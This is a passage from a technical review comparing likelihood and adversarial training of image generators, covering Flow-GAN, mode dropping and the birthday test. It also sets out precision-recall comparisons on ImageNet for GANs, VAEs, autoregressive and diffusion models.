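*Flow-GAN* (Grover, Dhar and Ermon, 2017) used Real NVP for CIFAR-10 and a simpler flow called NICE for MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits. Its adversarial objective was the Wasserstein one, with a penalty that limits the critic's steepness. It also tested a hybrid objective, which adds −λ E_data[log p_model(x)] to the generator's adversarial loss, with λ set to 1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on MNIST.

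They judged CIFAR-10 samples by the Inception Score. A classifier assigns label probabilities p(y | x) to each generated image, p(y) is their average over all generated images, and the score is

exp(E_model[KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y))]).

The Inception score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the labels vary across images. The MODE score, used for MNIST, also compares the label frequencies with those of the training set. Higher values are better for both scores.

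| Training | CIFAR-10 Inception Score | CIFAR-10 bits per dimension | MNIST MODE score | MNIST negative log-likelihood (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 2.92 | 3.54 | 7.42 | −3,334.56 |
| Adversarial | 5.76 | 8.53 | 9.24 | −1,604.09 |
| Hybrid | 3.90 | 4.21 | 9.37 | −3,342.95 |

On CIFAR-10, the network's Inception Score was nearly twice as high with adversarial training as with likelihood training, but its likelihood was worse than that of uniform guessing. The hybrid fell between the two on both measures. On MNIST, the hybrid had the best Inception Score and the best likelihood.

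However, each row of this table combines two versions of a network. The likelihood comes from the point in training with the best validation likelihood, and the sample score from the point with the best samples. These points are far apart for the adversarial model, because its likelihood got worse as training continued. The published version of January 2018 gives MNIST likelihoods at the point with the best MODE score. The negative log-likelihood there was 26,350 nats for adversarial training, −3,288 for likelihood training and −3,122 for the hybrid. The gap between the two pure objectives is almost 30,000 nats at this point, compared with 1,730 in the table. The larger gap is about 55 bits per pixel, although a pixel takes only 8 bits to store. The hybrid also no longer has the best likelihood.

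Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues noticed in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (2020) that the CIFAR-10 figures of 5.76 and 8.53 also seem to come from different times. When they repeated the experiment with a similar flow, adversarial training often reached infinite bits per dimension within a few hundred iterations. Their hybrid had a better FID (420) than likelihood training (790) or adversarial training (850), but all three values are very poor.

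Grover and colleagues could rule out memorisation as the cause of the bad likelihoods. A network that had memorised its training images would assign them a much higher likelihood than validation images, but the two likelihoods worsened together.

Grover and colleagues then compared the adversarial model with a baseline that does memorise, an equally weighted mixture of Gaussians of width σ, one centred on each training image. With a small σ, its samples are training images with slight noise. On both datasets, the mixture beat the adversarial network on sample score and held-out likelihood for a range of widths. The first version of the paper, from May 2017, has the same headline numbers but makes a stronger claim, that a mixture beat the best likelihood the adversarial model had reached at any time. The published version compares the mixture only with the likelihood at the model's best sample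 score, which is much easier to beat.

The baseline also casts doubt on the sample scores, because a method that has learned nothing beyond its training set can beat a GAN on them. A generator that drew just one perfect picture of each of ten classes would get the highest score a ten-class classifier allows. *A Note on the Inception Score* (2018) concludes that the score doesn't give useful guidance for comparing models.

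### The same experiment on faces

Also in May 2017, Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained Real NVPs of three depths on 32-by-32-pixel celebrity faces in *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*. Adversarial training produced more coherent faces than likelihood training. The difference was clearest for the shallowest network, which produced only locally plausible patches when trained by likelihood.

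The deepest likelihood-trained network needed 4.27 bits per dimension for validation faces and 4.35 for its own samples, so it assigned them similar likelihoods. The adversarial version did worse than uniform guessing on validation faces. All 19,867 faces had low likelihoods, so a few outliers don't explain the result. The adversarial version's figure for its own samples was −1.12 bits per dimension.

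The average for a model's own samples estimates the model's entropy, and data with noise one grey level wide in every pixel can't have an entropy below zero. The negative value therefore means that the generator failed to reproduce even the noise the researchers had added. Its distribution is wrong for the noisy data, but no viewer would notice this error.

Danihelka and colleagues also trained an independent critic on validation faces and generated samples, but did not pass its gradients to the generator. This critic ranked the likelihood-trained networks correctly by depth. By its measure, the shallow and deep adversarial networks were about the same distance from the data, which suggests that the critic used in training was the limiting factor. Both kinds of network were also closer to the training faces than to test faces. The adversarial model's likelihood curves had not shown this overfitting,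 so the matching curves in Flow-GAN are weaker evidence against memorisation than they look.

### How the scores come apart

The mixture that Theis and colleagues described, 1% good model and 99% noise, has a log-likelihood at most 4.61 nats per image lower than the good model alone. For a 32-by-32 colour image, the difference is at most 4.61 / (3,072 × 0.693), or about 0.002 bits per dimension. If the good model scored 3.54 bits per dimension, the mixture would also score 3.54 when rounded to two decimals.

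Huang, Makhzani and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Lossy Compression Rates of Deep Generative Models*, tried this on a real VAE for MNIST. They drew the hidden vector from a much wider distribution for nearly every sample, so the VAE mostly produced garbage, but its log-likelihood hardly changed.

Such a model can still be useful. Theis and colleagues point out that a real image is overwhelmingly more likely to have come from the good component than from the noise component. The mixture would therefore classify images or fill in missing pixels almost as well as the good model alone.

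They also reverse the example by replacing the noise with a source of realistic pictures. Applied to Flow-GAN, this would mean drawing 99% of samples from the adversarial CIFAR-10 network and 1% from the likelihood-trained one. The combination would score at most 3.542 bits per dimension, with an Inception Score close to 5.76, easily beating the hybrid on both measures without further training. So the hybrid's compromise between the two scores is unnecessary. Doing well on both also doesn't show that a model has recovered the true distribution, since 99% of the combination's samples would still omit whatever the adversarial network omits.

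### Wrong distribution or thin support

The adversarial networks, by contrast, produce reasonable samples but have an extremely poor likelihood. Grover and colleagues traced this to the generator's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how the generator stretches and squeezes noise in each direction. On MNIST, the adversarial generator squeezed noise about two million times more per direction than the likelihood-trained one, on geometric average. On CIFAR-10, the factor was about 19. The adversarial generator's samples therefore lie close to a thin surface, as in the earlier line example, even though the network could have filled the whole space.

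A generator can incur a very large likelihood penalty just because its distribution is too thin in some directions. Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1 and the generator's samples have a Gaussian spread of only 0.0001 in one direction. The noise added to the real images has a standard deviation of about 0.00113, so the average penalty for that direction is ½ × (0.00113/0.0001)², or about 64 nats. A few hundred such directions would account for a gap of the size seen on MNIST.

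This probably isn't the full explanation. Behrmann and colleagues first suspected that numerical errors in the inverse caused the huge values. But they also found huge values in smaller, stable networks whose Jacobians were not badly stretched, so neither numerical error nor thin support easily explains them. They did not identify the cause. Danihelka and colleagues mapped validation faces back to noise and found that two of the coordinates had standard deviations of 3.95 and 8.96, compared with 1 for the generator's input noise. This could mean that real faces are very unlike the generator's samples, but the differences could also be tiny, because inverting a thin map magnifies them.

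One way to separate the explanations is to spread out the GAN's distribution with noise before measuring it. Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016) did this for ordinary, non-invertible networks on MNIST in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*. They trained the same decoder as a VAE and as a GAN, and added Gaussian noise of a fixed width to its output. They estimated the likelihood by annealed importance sampling, which moves in many small steps from random hidden vectors to those that could have produced a given image. On simulated data, the estimates were off by at most about 10 nats.

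With 50 hidden dimensions, the VAE's test log-likelihood was 991 nats and the GAN's was 627. The VAE overfitted more, with 1,299 nats on training images against the GAN's 648. The comparison favours the VAE because it had trained with this kind of noise. To see how much this mattered, Wu and colleagues chose the best noise width separately for each image. The GAN gained about 79 nats on validation images, far less than the 364-nat gap on test images.

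They also found visible errors in the larger GAN's samples, where 37 of 100 were ones and only one was a two. Wrong digit frequencies can't explain the gap, because making a digit ten times too rare lowers the log-likelihood by at most log 10, or 2.3 nats, per image. So Wu and colleagues looked for finer omissions by searching for hidden vectors that would reproduce particular real digits. A smaller GAN, with 10 hidden dimensions, turned many real twos into other digits, while a VAE of the same size reproduced them all. The larger GAN did much better, and its errors were mostly in style.

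Adding noise to a model's distribution doesn't always favour likelihood training. When Grover and colleagues applied annealed importance sampling to their MNIST flows, the adversarial network ranked first and the likelihood-trained one last, the reverse of their order by exact likelihood. They took this as a failure of annealed importance sampling, but the adversarial flow may really be better once noise has widened its narrow distribution. The estimates aren't enough to decide between these explanations, because they are only lower bounds on the log-likelihood and may be looser for some networks than for others.

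Huang and colleagues measured how many bits about the hidden vector are needed to reproduce a test image to within a given error, which avoids fixing a noise level. They argue that lossless figures for GANs, which can reach 10¹⁴ bits per dimension, don't reflect how good the models are. On MNIST, with the same decoder, VAEs reproduced test digits more accurately than GANs when many bits were available. GANs did better than VAEs with large hidden vectors when very few bits were available and the output was close to a random sample.

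The extreme likelihoods therefore show that the adversarial distributions were wrong, but they do not reliably measure how wrong. The missing twos are better evidence that a GAN had failed to learn something important, though this evidence comes from small networks trained on digits.

### What these networks can't settle

Flow-GAN's likelihood-trained model was weaker than it had to be. In *Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models*, Lucas, Shmelkov and colleagues (2019) evaluated the publicly released Real NVP. At 3.5 bits per dimension, it had an Inception Score of 4.5, well above Flow-GAN's 2.92 at practically the same likelihood. PixelCNN++, a likelihood-trained autoregressive model, scored 5.5 at 2.9 bits, nearly matching the adversarially trained flow. The adversarially trained flow was at a disadvantage too, since a Wasserstein GAN with an ordinary generator scored 7.9.

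Lucas and colleagues also ran their own comparison on CIFAR-10 with nearly identical generators. For the GAN, they added noise and computed an approximate bound on the likelihood.

| Training | Inception Score | FID | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (GAN) | 6.8 | 31.4 | about 7.0 |
| Likelihood (VAE) | 2.0 | 171.0 | 4.4 |
| Both | 5.1 | 58.6 | 4.4 |
| Both, with a small flow added | 7.1 | 28.0 | 3.9 |

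At first, combining the objectives gave intermediate samples. The VAE part assumed that pixels were independent given the hidden vector, which is a poor assumption for photographs. As a result, likelihood training produced blurry samples, which a discriminator easily detects. The small flow removed that assumption, and the combined model then beat both pure versions on all three measures. Misspecified models therefore caused at least part of the conflict seen in 2017, as the theory would predict.

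We can't extrapolate from these results to current image generators, which are far larger and have different architectures. There are newer tests for those, such as the comparison on flow-matching models (close relatives of diffusion models) in *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The 2017 scores also measure very little of the variety within a class, so we can't tell from an Inception Score of 5.76 whether the adversarial network could draw thousands of different horses or only a few dozen.

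## How many different faces a GAN can produce

A generator can produce good pictures but only a small number of different ones, and a viewer who sees a few dozen samples won't notice. Arora, Ge and colleagues proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) that a discriminator of limited size can fail to detect a generator that only draws from a fixed list of images. Arora and Zhang then looked for this failure in trained GANs in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) by searching for near-duplicates among generated faces.

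### A finite list that fools the discriminator

Suppose a generator stores m images, drawn independently from the true distribution, and outputs one of them at random each time. Suppose also that the discriminator has p parameters and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Arora and colleagues proved that once m reaches about p log p / ε², ignoring constants, almost certainly no setting of the parameters makes the average score on the stored images differ from the average score on real data by more than ε.

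The proof starts with a single discriminator, chosen before the list is drawn. Its average score on the list is an average of m independent numbers between 0 and 1, so when m is large it is probably close to the discriminator's average score over the true distribution. The probability that the two averages differ by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2mε²).

The list has to fool every discriminator at once, and there are infinitely many. But a tiny change in the parameters hardly changes the scores, so it is enough to check a fine grid of settings. With k values per parameter the grid has k^p points, and the probability that the list fails at any of them is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

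k^p × 2 exp(−2mε²) = 2 exp(p log k − 2mε²).

This is negligible once m is well above p log k / (2ε²). The grid spacing must shrink as p grows, so k is roughly proportional to p/ε, which gives the p log p in the theorem. Every other discriminator is close to a grid point, so its scores add only a small error.

A discriminator with a million 32-bit parameters has exactly 2^(32,000,000) settings, so no grid is needed. With ε = 0.1, the calculation gives a list of about 1.1 billion images. That is far more than most training sets contain, but the length doesn't depend on how varied the true distribution is, and it would be the same if there were 10^100 distinguishable faces. A list of this length is enough, but a much shorter one might also work.

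More training data doesn't help, because the limit comes from the size of the discriminator. Searching for copied training images doesn't help either, because the generator's list can consist entirely of new images. Held-out likelihood would expose the problem, since a generator limited to that list gives zero probability to any other image.

Removing the limit on the discriminator's size wouldn't help, for the same reason Chae restricted his discriminators. In Arora and colleagues' example, a typical point of a high-dimensional Gaussian is at distance 1 from the centre, yet the Wasserstein distance between two sets of samples from the same Gaussian stays above 1 unless the sets are exponentially large in the dimension.

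### The birthday test

The theorem shows that a bad solution exists, but training might never reach it. To find out, Arora and Zhang used the arithmetic of shared birthdays. If a generator chooses among N equally likely images, a batch of s samples contains about s²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/N. So

P(no duplicate) ≈ exp(−s²/(2N)).

If half of all batches of s faces contain a duplicate, the number of different faces, N, is s²/(2 log 2), or about 0.72 s². Arora and Zhang used the simpler approximation N ≈ s².

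They ran the test on GANs trained on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of 11,000 celebrities. The GANs included DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, and ALI, which also trains an encoder that maps images back to noise vectors. A program picked out the 20 pairs of images in each batch with the closest pixel values, and a person then checked them for duplicates.

| Model | Batch size with a duplicate about half the time | N by the s² rule | N by the formula |
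|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 400 | 160,000 | 115,000 |
| ALI | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 721,000 |

When each batch had 640 faces, 90% of DCGAN's batches contained a duplicate. This implies that DCGAN can produce about 89,000 different faces, which roughly agrees with the estimate from the other batch size. The duplicated faces looked different from the closest training photographs, so DCGAN was not simply copying its training data.

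According to *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017), the visual check rules out false positives. The program may also have missed some duplicates, in which case the true numbers of distinct faces are lower. But viewers may disagree about what counts as a duplicate, and Arora and Zhang describe neither a panel of raters nor a written criterion. They also report no control test on real photographs. A control would have been useful because a batch of 400 real CelebA photographs would contain about seven pairs showing the same person, though usually with a different pose and background.

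Uneven probabilities also produce duplicates. If one face had a probability of 10% and the rest were spread over billions of others, a batch of only 20 would contain that face at least twice about 61% of the time. The s² rule would then give an estimate of fewer than 400 images. The figure of 160,000 is therefore better read as an effective number, which falls when the generator repeats some faces too often. Arora and Zhang acknowledge this and point out that such repetition would itself be a failure of training. They found an apparent case in a Stacked GAN trained on CIFAR-10, which drew one particular car very often. Duplicates appeared in batches of 50 cars, while aeroplanes required batches of 500.

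The test was inconclusive on bedroom photographs. About 5% of DCGAN's bedrooms shared a fixed noise pattern, and once Arora and Zhang ignored these, even the most similar pairs looked different. They also tried the test on a VAE trained on CelebA, but its faces were too blurry to tell whether two were the same. The birthday test therefore gives evidence about GANs but doesn't compare them with likelihood training.

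A high count doesn't show that a model matches the data. A program that replayed all 200,000 CelebA photographs would have a higher count than DCGAN. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (Izutov, 2018) reported a score three times the size of its training set, compared with 0.8 times for DCGAN. But its training set had only 20,000 photographs, so the estimate was about 60,000 faces, well below DCGAN's.

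### What the generators leave out

To find out which content GANs leave out, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, compared the area covered by each of 336 kinds of object in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real scenes. They measured these areas with a segmentation network, which labels each pixel by kind of object. A Progressive GAN trained on churches produced too few people, cars and fences. For bedrooms, they summarised the differences with the FID formula, using object areas as the features. The distance fell from 428.4 for WGAN-GP (a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty) to 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Even StyleGAN produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

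The segmentation network could be counting few people because the generator draws them too badly to be recognised. Bau and colleagues therefore searched for the closest picture to each real photograph that the generator's later layers could make. If those layers can't make a picture, the whole generator can't either. The search reproduced the generator's own images almost perfectly, but when it was applied to real photographs, large human figures disappeared and background filled their place.

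The formula for the optimal discriminator suggests why a generator might leave people out rather than draw them badly. Suppose a fifth of real church photographs show people, and a generator never draws people but is otherwise perfect. The optimal discriminator gives each of its pictures a score of 0.8/1.8, or 0.44, instead of 0.5, because the only evidence that they are fake is that churches without people are slightly too common. If the generator drew a person badly, the discriminator could easily identify that picture as fake.

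Bau and colleagues tested only GANs. Richardson and Weiss (2018), in *On GANs and GMMs*, compared both kinds of training on CelebA. They sorted the training photographs into groups by pixel similarity, assigned 20,000 samples from each model to the nearest group, and counted the groups whose share differed significantly from the training data. At their 5% significance level, a perfect model should fail in about 5% of groups. These are the results with 200 groups:

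| Source of the 20,000 pictures | Groups with the wrong share |
|---|---|
| Real test photographs | 7% |
| Gaussian mixture, likelihood training | 12% |
| Gaussian mixture, adversarial training | 30% |
| WGAN-GP | 32% |
| DCGAN | 69% |
| VAE | 73% |
| BEGAN | 85% |

The two Gaussian mixtures are the most informative rows because they are the same kind of model trained in two ways. Adversarial training made the mixture's faces about as sharp as those of WGAN-GP, but more of the groups had the wrong share and the likelihood was far worse. The mixture's noise also shrank early in training, much as the adversarially trained flows had collapsed towards a thin surface.

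The test may favour the likelihood-trained mixture, because its training starts from clusters much like the groups used for scoring. Mixtures trained from other starting points did slightly worse but still beat most GANs. The adversarially trained mixture may also have had fewer components, 500 rather than 1,000. The VAE did worse than DCGAN, so likelihood training doesn't guarantee that a model gets the proportions right.

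### Discriminators designed for the generator

Arora and colleagues' theorem assumes the generator can produce any list of images. Real generators may be unable to do this, because a network that smoothly stretches Gaussian noise doesn't easily produce a list of separate pictures. Arora and colleagues constructed a single network that selects at random among fixed outputs, but it needs roughly p² parameters to fool a discriminator with p parameters.

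Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, built their reply on this limitation. A discriminator doesn't have to detect every wrong distribution, only those that its generator can make. Let gap(P, Q) be the largest difference in average score that any allowed discriminator can find between the true distribution P and the generator's distribution Q, and let W be the Wasserstein distance. Bai and colleagues looked for discriminators for which

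c · W(P, Q)^a ≤ gap(P, Q) ≤ W(P, Q)

holds, up to constants, for every Q the generator can produce, with a between 1 and 2. The left-hand inequality guarantees diversity. If the gap is small, the Wasserstein distance must be small too, and a generator that had dropped a large part of the data would have a large one. These discriminators are also simple enough that the gap measured on a moderate sample is close to the true gap.

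For Gaussian distributions in d dimensions, discriminators with a single unit, max(0, v·x + b), are enough, although c shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. For generators that are invertible networks, Bai and colleagues designed discriminators with one extra layer and proved the inequality with a = 2. They extended the result to some generators whose output lies on a low-dimensional surface.

The guarantee mostly assumes that the generator family contains the true distribution, and it requires a discriminator trained to its optimum. Nobody has shown that the first condition holds for photographs. Bai and colleagues themselves took Flow-GAN's very poor likelihoods as a sign that no invertible network generates real images. On the second condition, they observe that a well-trained discriminator can often tell a finished GAN's samples from real data. In those cases the generator hasn't fooled every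 discriminator of that size, so the finite-list theorem can't be the full explanation. They conjecture that GANs lose diversity because of poor optimisation.

### Why GANs drop modes

*PacGAN* (2017) lists unsuitable objectives and weak discriminators among the proposed explanations for mode dropping. An objective can be unsuitable because of the divergence it targets, and Jensen-Shannon is the one usually blamed. But GANs trained on forward KL also drop modes, which is why Goodfellow doubted this explanation.

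*Learning Implicit Generative Models by Teaching Explicit Ones* (2018) explains that estimates of forward KL have the same sampling problem that makes the likelihood gradient so noisy for a GAN. The estimate is the average of r log r over the generator's own samples, where r is again the true density divided by the model's. Suppose the data is half cats and half dogs, and the generator draws a dog once in 10,000 samples. The true divergence is 3.9 nats. But 99.4% of batches of 64 contain no dog, so the penalty for rarely drawing dogs is absent from their estimate, which is −0.35 even if the discriminator's ratios are exact.

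Other experiments suggest that the divergence does matter when the estimate is better. *A Unified f-divergence Framework Generalizing VAE and GAN* (2022) adds a density estimator to the usual two networks. On MNIST, its Jensen-Shannon training produced only two distinct digits, while KL training produced all ten. *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching* (2025) compared divergences for compressing a diffusion model into a single step. Forward KL gave a better FID than Jensen-Shannon on CIFAR-10 (1.92 against 2.00) but a worse one on a much larger set of web images (8.70 against 7.45), and the paper suggests that inaccurate density ratios from the discriminator contributed. However, FID doesn't count missing modes.

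The evidence that discriminator capacity affects how many different faces a GAN can produce comes mainly from Arora and Zhang. They varied the size of DCGAN's discriminator about 64-fold with other settings fixed, and the estimated number of faces grew almost in proportion before levelling off. This matches the theorem's prediction, but they called the experiment a crude first test.

Training dynamics offer a third explanation. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator's best response is to put all its samples on the image the discriminator scores highest. The discriminator then learns to reject that image, and the generator moves to another. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) describes this cycling on a mixture of Gaussians, where the generator produced one peak at a time. Goodfellow's theoretical guarantee requires the generator to do well against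 the discriminator's best response, but alternating gradient steps may solve the game in the opposite order, with the generator responding last.

The generator's loss also affects how much each sample counts. *Sample weighting as an explanation for mode collapse in generative adversarial networks* (2020) compared the original loss with the now common loss, which maximises log D(G(z)). On a ring of Gaussians, the original loss matched the frequencies of the peaks much better. But in some settings both losses covered every peak, and in others both dropped some.

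### R3GAN and diffusion models

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* by changing only the loss. Each colour image in their test data, StackedMNIST, combines three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 equally common combinations that a digit classifier can count. The GAN produced 693 of them when trained with the usual loss. With a relativistic loss, the same small networks produced all 1,000, so discriminator capacity can't explain the missing 307.

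The usual discriminator scores each picture separately, so the generator can succeed by moving all its samples just past a single boundary between real and fake. The relativistic loss pairs each generated picture G(z) with a real one x and depends on the difference D(G(z)) − D(x), so generated pictures are scored relative to real pictures of every kind. Huang and colleagues cite a proof by Sun and colleagues that this loss has no local minima in which modes are missing, whereas the usual loss has exponentially many. Gradient training may still fail to find the global minimum. Huang and colleagues added two penalties on the steepness of the discriminator, one at real pictures and one at generated ones. With only the penalty at real pictures, training diverged under either loss.

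R3GAN combines this loss with a modern convolutional architecture. Huang and colleagues compared it with earlier models on StackedMNIST, measuring reverse KL between the frequencies of the combinations:

| Model | Combinations found | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 940 | 0.42 |
| WGAN-GP | 959 | 0.73 |
| PacGAN | 992 | 0.28 |
| Adversarial score matching | 1,000 | 1.49 |
| VAEBM | 1,000 | 0.087 |
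| DDGAN | 1,000 | 0.071 |
| R3GAN | 1,000 | 0.029 |

Finding every combination is a weak requirement. Adversarial score matching, a relative of diffusion that adds a discriminator, found all of them but had a worse reverse KL than GANs that missed some, so its frequencies must have been very uneven. R3GAN did well on both coverage and reverse KL. But each combination makes up 0.1% of this data, and the test provides little evidence about rare content or variety within a combination.

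On photographs of faces, R3GAN improved recall from StyleGAN2's 0.43 to 0.49 and FID from 3.78 to 2.75. Most of the gain in FID seems to come from the architecture. In a shorter series of training runs, the new loss alone reduced the FID of a stripped-down StyleGAN2 from 12.46 to 11.65, and the new architecture then reduced it to 7.05.

Diffusion models produce samples sharp enough for a birthday test, but there seems to be no well-known test of one. The StackedMNIST comparison is not a substitute, because DDGAN is a hybrid that trains its denoising steps with a discriminator. Likelihood training can cover all 1,000 combinations in nearly the right proportions, as VAEBM does by combining a VAE with a second likelihood-trained model. For ordinary diffusion models, the available evidence is mostly recall, and Huang and colleagues found R3GAN's recall similar to or slightly lower than that of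 diffusion models.

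## ImageNet: precision and recall of GANs, VAEs, autoregressive and diffusion models

ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, including goldfish, spatulas and Pembroke Welsh corgis. These photographs are far more varied than images of faces or handwritten digits, and researchers have tested every major family of generator on ImageNet. They usually have the generator produce images of given classes at 256 by 256 pixels, then score 50,000 of them.

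The figures below come from three papers. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) reports scores for a large GAN, BigGAN-deep, and the paper's own diffusion model, ADM, both computed with the same code. It takes the VQ-VAE-2 figures from earlier work. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects published scores for later models and adds its own Drifting Models, which generate an image in one step and have no discriminator. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds another one-step model, W-Flow. Its comparison lists FID but not precision or recall, so those entries are dashes.

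| Model | Family | FID | Precision | Recall | Sampling steps | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | GAN | 6.95 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 1 | No, but truncation |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.30 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 1 | Not at sampling |
| VQ-VAE-2 | VAE and autoregressive | 31.11 | 0.36 | 0.57 | One per code | No |
| ADM | Diffusion | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 250 | No |
| ADM | Diffusion | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 250 | Scale 1 |
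| ADM | Diffusion | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 250 | Scale 10 |
| DiT-XL/2 | Diffusion | 2.27 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 250 | Yes |
| SiT-XL/2 | Flow matching | 2.06 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 250 | Yes |
| VAR-d30 | Autoregressive | 1.92 | – | – | 10 | Yes |
| RAE + DiT | Diffusion | 1.13 | – | – | 50 | Yes |
| Drifting Model, latent B/2 | One-step, no discriminator | 1.75 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 1 | In training |
| Drifting Model, pixel B/16 | One-step, no discriminator | 1.76 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 1 | In training |
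| W-Flow XL/2 | One-step, no discriminator | 1.29 | – | – | 1 | In training |

VQ-VAE-2 is both a VAE and an autoregressive model. An encoder compresses each photograph into a grid of codes from a fixed list, an autoregressive model learns which codes go together, and a decoder turns the codes back into a picture. VAR is also autoregressive, but it predicts the whole picture at one resolution after another, so it needs only ten steps. *Condition Errors Refinement in Autoregressive Image Generation with Diffusion Loss* (2026) reports a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.63 for a recent autoregressive model, close to the diffusion models' scores.

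BigGAN-deep has nearly the highest precision and the lowest recall in the table, which fits the usual view that GANs make realistic pictures but leave a lot out. Dhariwal and Nichol also saw the difference in the samples. Their guided diffusion model generated close-ups of ostrich heads, single flamingos, and tench (a freshwater fish) with no one holding them, all of which were missing from BigGAN-deep's samples. But the three ADM rows come from one trained network, whose recall ranges from 0.63 to 0.32 depending on a setting the user chooses after training.

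### Truncation and guidance

BigGAN's setting, truncation, limits the random Gaussian numbers that the generator turns into a picture. With truncation τ, the sampler redraws any number outside −2τ to 2τ, so the generator receives only fairly typical inputs. At τ = 2 this changes almost nothing, because a Gaussian number falls outside ±4 about once in 16,000 draws. At τ = 0.2 every number lies between −0.4 and 0.4, and the pictures become cleaner and more alike. The BigGAN-deep row in the table uses τ = 1.

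Diffusion models use guidance. In Dhariwal and Nichol's version, a separate classifier learns to recognise the classes in noisy images. At each denoising step, the diffusion model proposes a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ for the next, slightly cleaner image. The sampler then moves the mean to

μ + sΣ ∇log p(y | x_t),

where y is the requested class, x_t is the current noisy image and s is the guidance scale. Multiplying the gradient of a log-probability by s has the same effect as raising the probability to the power s. If the diffusion model already knows the class label, the sampler therefore aims, approximately, at a distribution proportional to

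p(x | y) · p(y | x)^s.

Suppose 70% of the photographs labelled "ferret" show the whole animal, and the classifier gives each a 0.9 probability of being a ferret. The other 30% show a ferret half hidden in a blanket, and each gets a probability of 0.3. At s = 1, the share of half-hidden ferrets falls from 30% to 12.5%, and at s = 4 it falls to about 0.5%.

Most later models use the method of *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), which needs no classifier. The same network learns to predict the noise both with and without the class label, and the sampler uses

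ε_guided = ε_without + w(ε_with − ε_without).

Here w = 1 means no guidance. By Bayes' rule, p(x | y)/p(x) is proportional to p(y | x), so the difference between the two predictions takes the place of the classifier's gradient, and w − 1 corresponds to s. Part of the paper's motive was the concern that classifier guidance might improve FID and the Inception Score without improving the images, since it can be read as an adversarial attack on a classifier and both metrics depend on one.

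Dhariwal and Nichol found a similar problem. In theory, a model trained without labels should produce the requested class at a guidance scale of s = 1. At that scale, their classifier gave the class a probability of about 50%, but the images didn't match it when people looked at them. At s = 10 the images did match, but recall fell from 0.65 to 0.44.

Guidance is designed to make a model sample from a distribution that differs from the true one, so it could only make a perfect model worse. Yet guidance at s = 1 improved ADM's FID from 10.94 to 4.59, presumably because the unguided model also produced many malformed pictures, and guidance removed more of those than of the good ones. This fits Zheng and colleagues' view that guidance compensates for the model spreading probability too widely, although guidance also introduces a bias towards typical pictures.

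### Comparing models at equal precision

BigGAN-deep has a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.28. ADM at guidance scale s = 10 is nearly the same, at 0.88 and 0.32. SiT-XL/2 scores 0.83 and 0.59 with guidance, but 0.68 and 0.67 without it. The gap between BigGAN-deep's recall of 0.28 and unguided SiT's 0.67 therefore mostly reflects sampling settings.

It makes more sense to compare recall at the same precision. Linear interpolation between the published points for each diffusion model gives ADM a recall of about 0.35 at BigGAN-deep's precision. At StyleGAN-XL's precision of 0.78, ADM's recall would be about 0.55 and SiT's about 0.62, compared with StyleGAN-XL's 0.53. The GANs' recall is still lower, but by 0.02 to 0.09 instead of 0.3 or more. These gaps are rough estimates because the true curves may not be straight.

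Dhariwal and Nichol compared guided diffusion with truncated BigGAN-deep at 128 by 128 pixels, varying the amount of guidance and truncation. Guided diffusion had a better FID at every Inception Score. It also had the better trade-off between precision and recall up to a certain precision, but truncation could reach higher precision.

Dhariwal and Nichol also trained models on single categories of photograph without labels, so they couldn't use classifier guidance. Their diffusion model, ADM, did modestly better than the GANs on both precision and recall. On cats, ADM had a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.52, against 0.58 and 0.43 for StyleGAN2. On bedrooms, it had 0.66 and 0.51, against 0.59 and 0.48 for StyleGAN. However, the original diffusion model of Ho and colleagues had a recall of only 0.45 on bedrooms, lower than StyleGAN's. Part of ADM's advantage comes from a better network,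 which Dhariwal and Nichol spent much of the paper improving.

Some changes raise one score without lowering the other. Generating small pictures first and enlarging them with a second diffusion model raised precision on ImageNet from 0.69 to 0.72 and left recall at 0.63. Such an improvement is better evidence of a closer match to the true distribution than a lower FID from guidance.

A single FID is misleading in the same way. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) compared SiT with Improved MeanFlow, a one-step relative of diffusion models. With each model at its recommended guidance, their FIDs were nearly equal, at 3.83 and 3.85. With guidance set to 7 for both, SiT's FID rose to 22.44 and Improved MeanFlow's only to 4.07. Using the same guidance made the comparison unfair because it put SiT far from its best setting and Improved MeanFlow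 close to its own.

### Training a classifier on generated pictures

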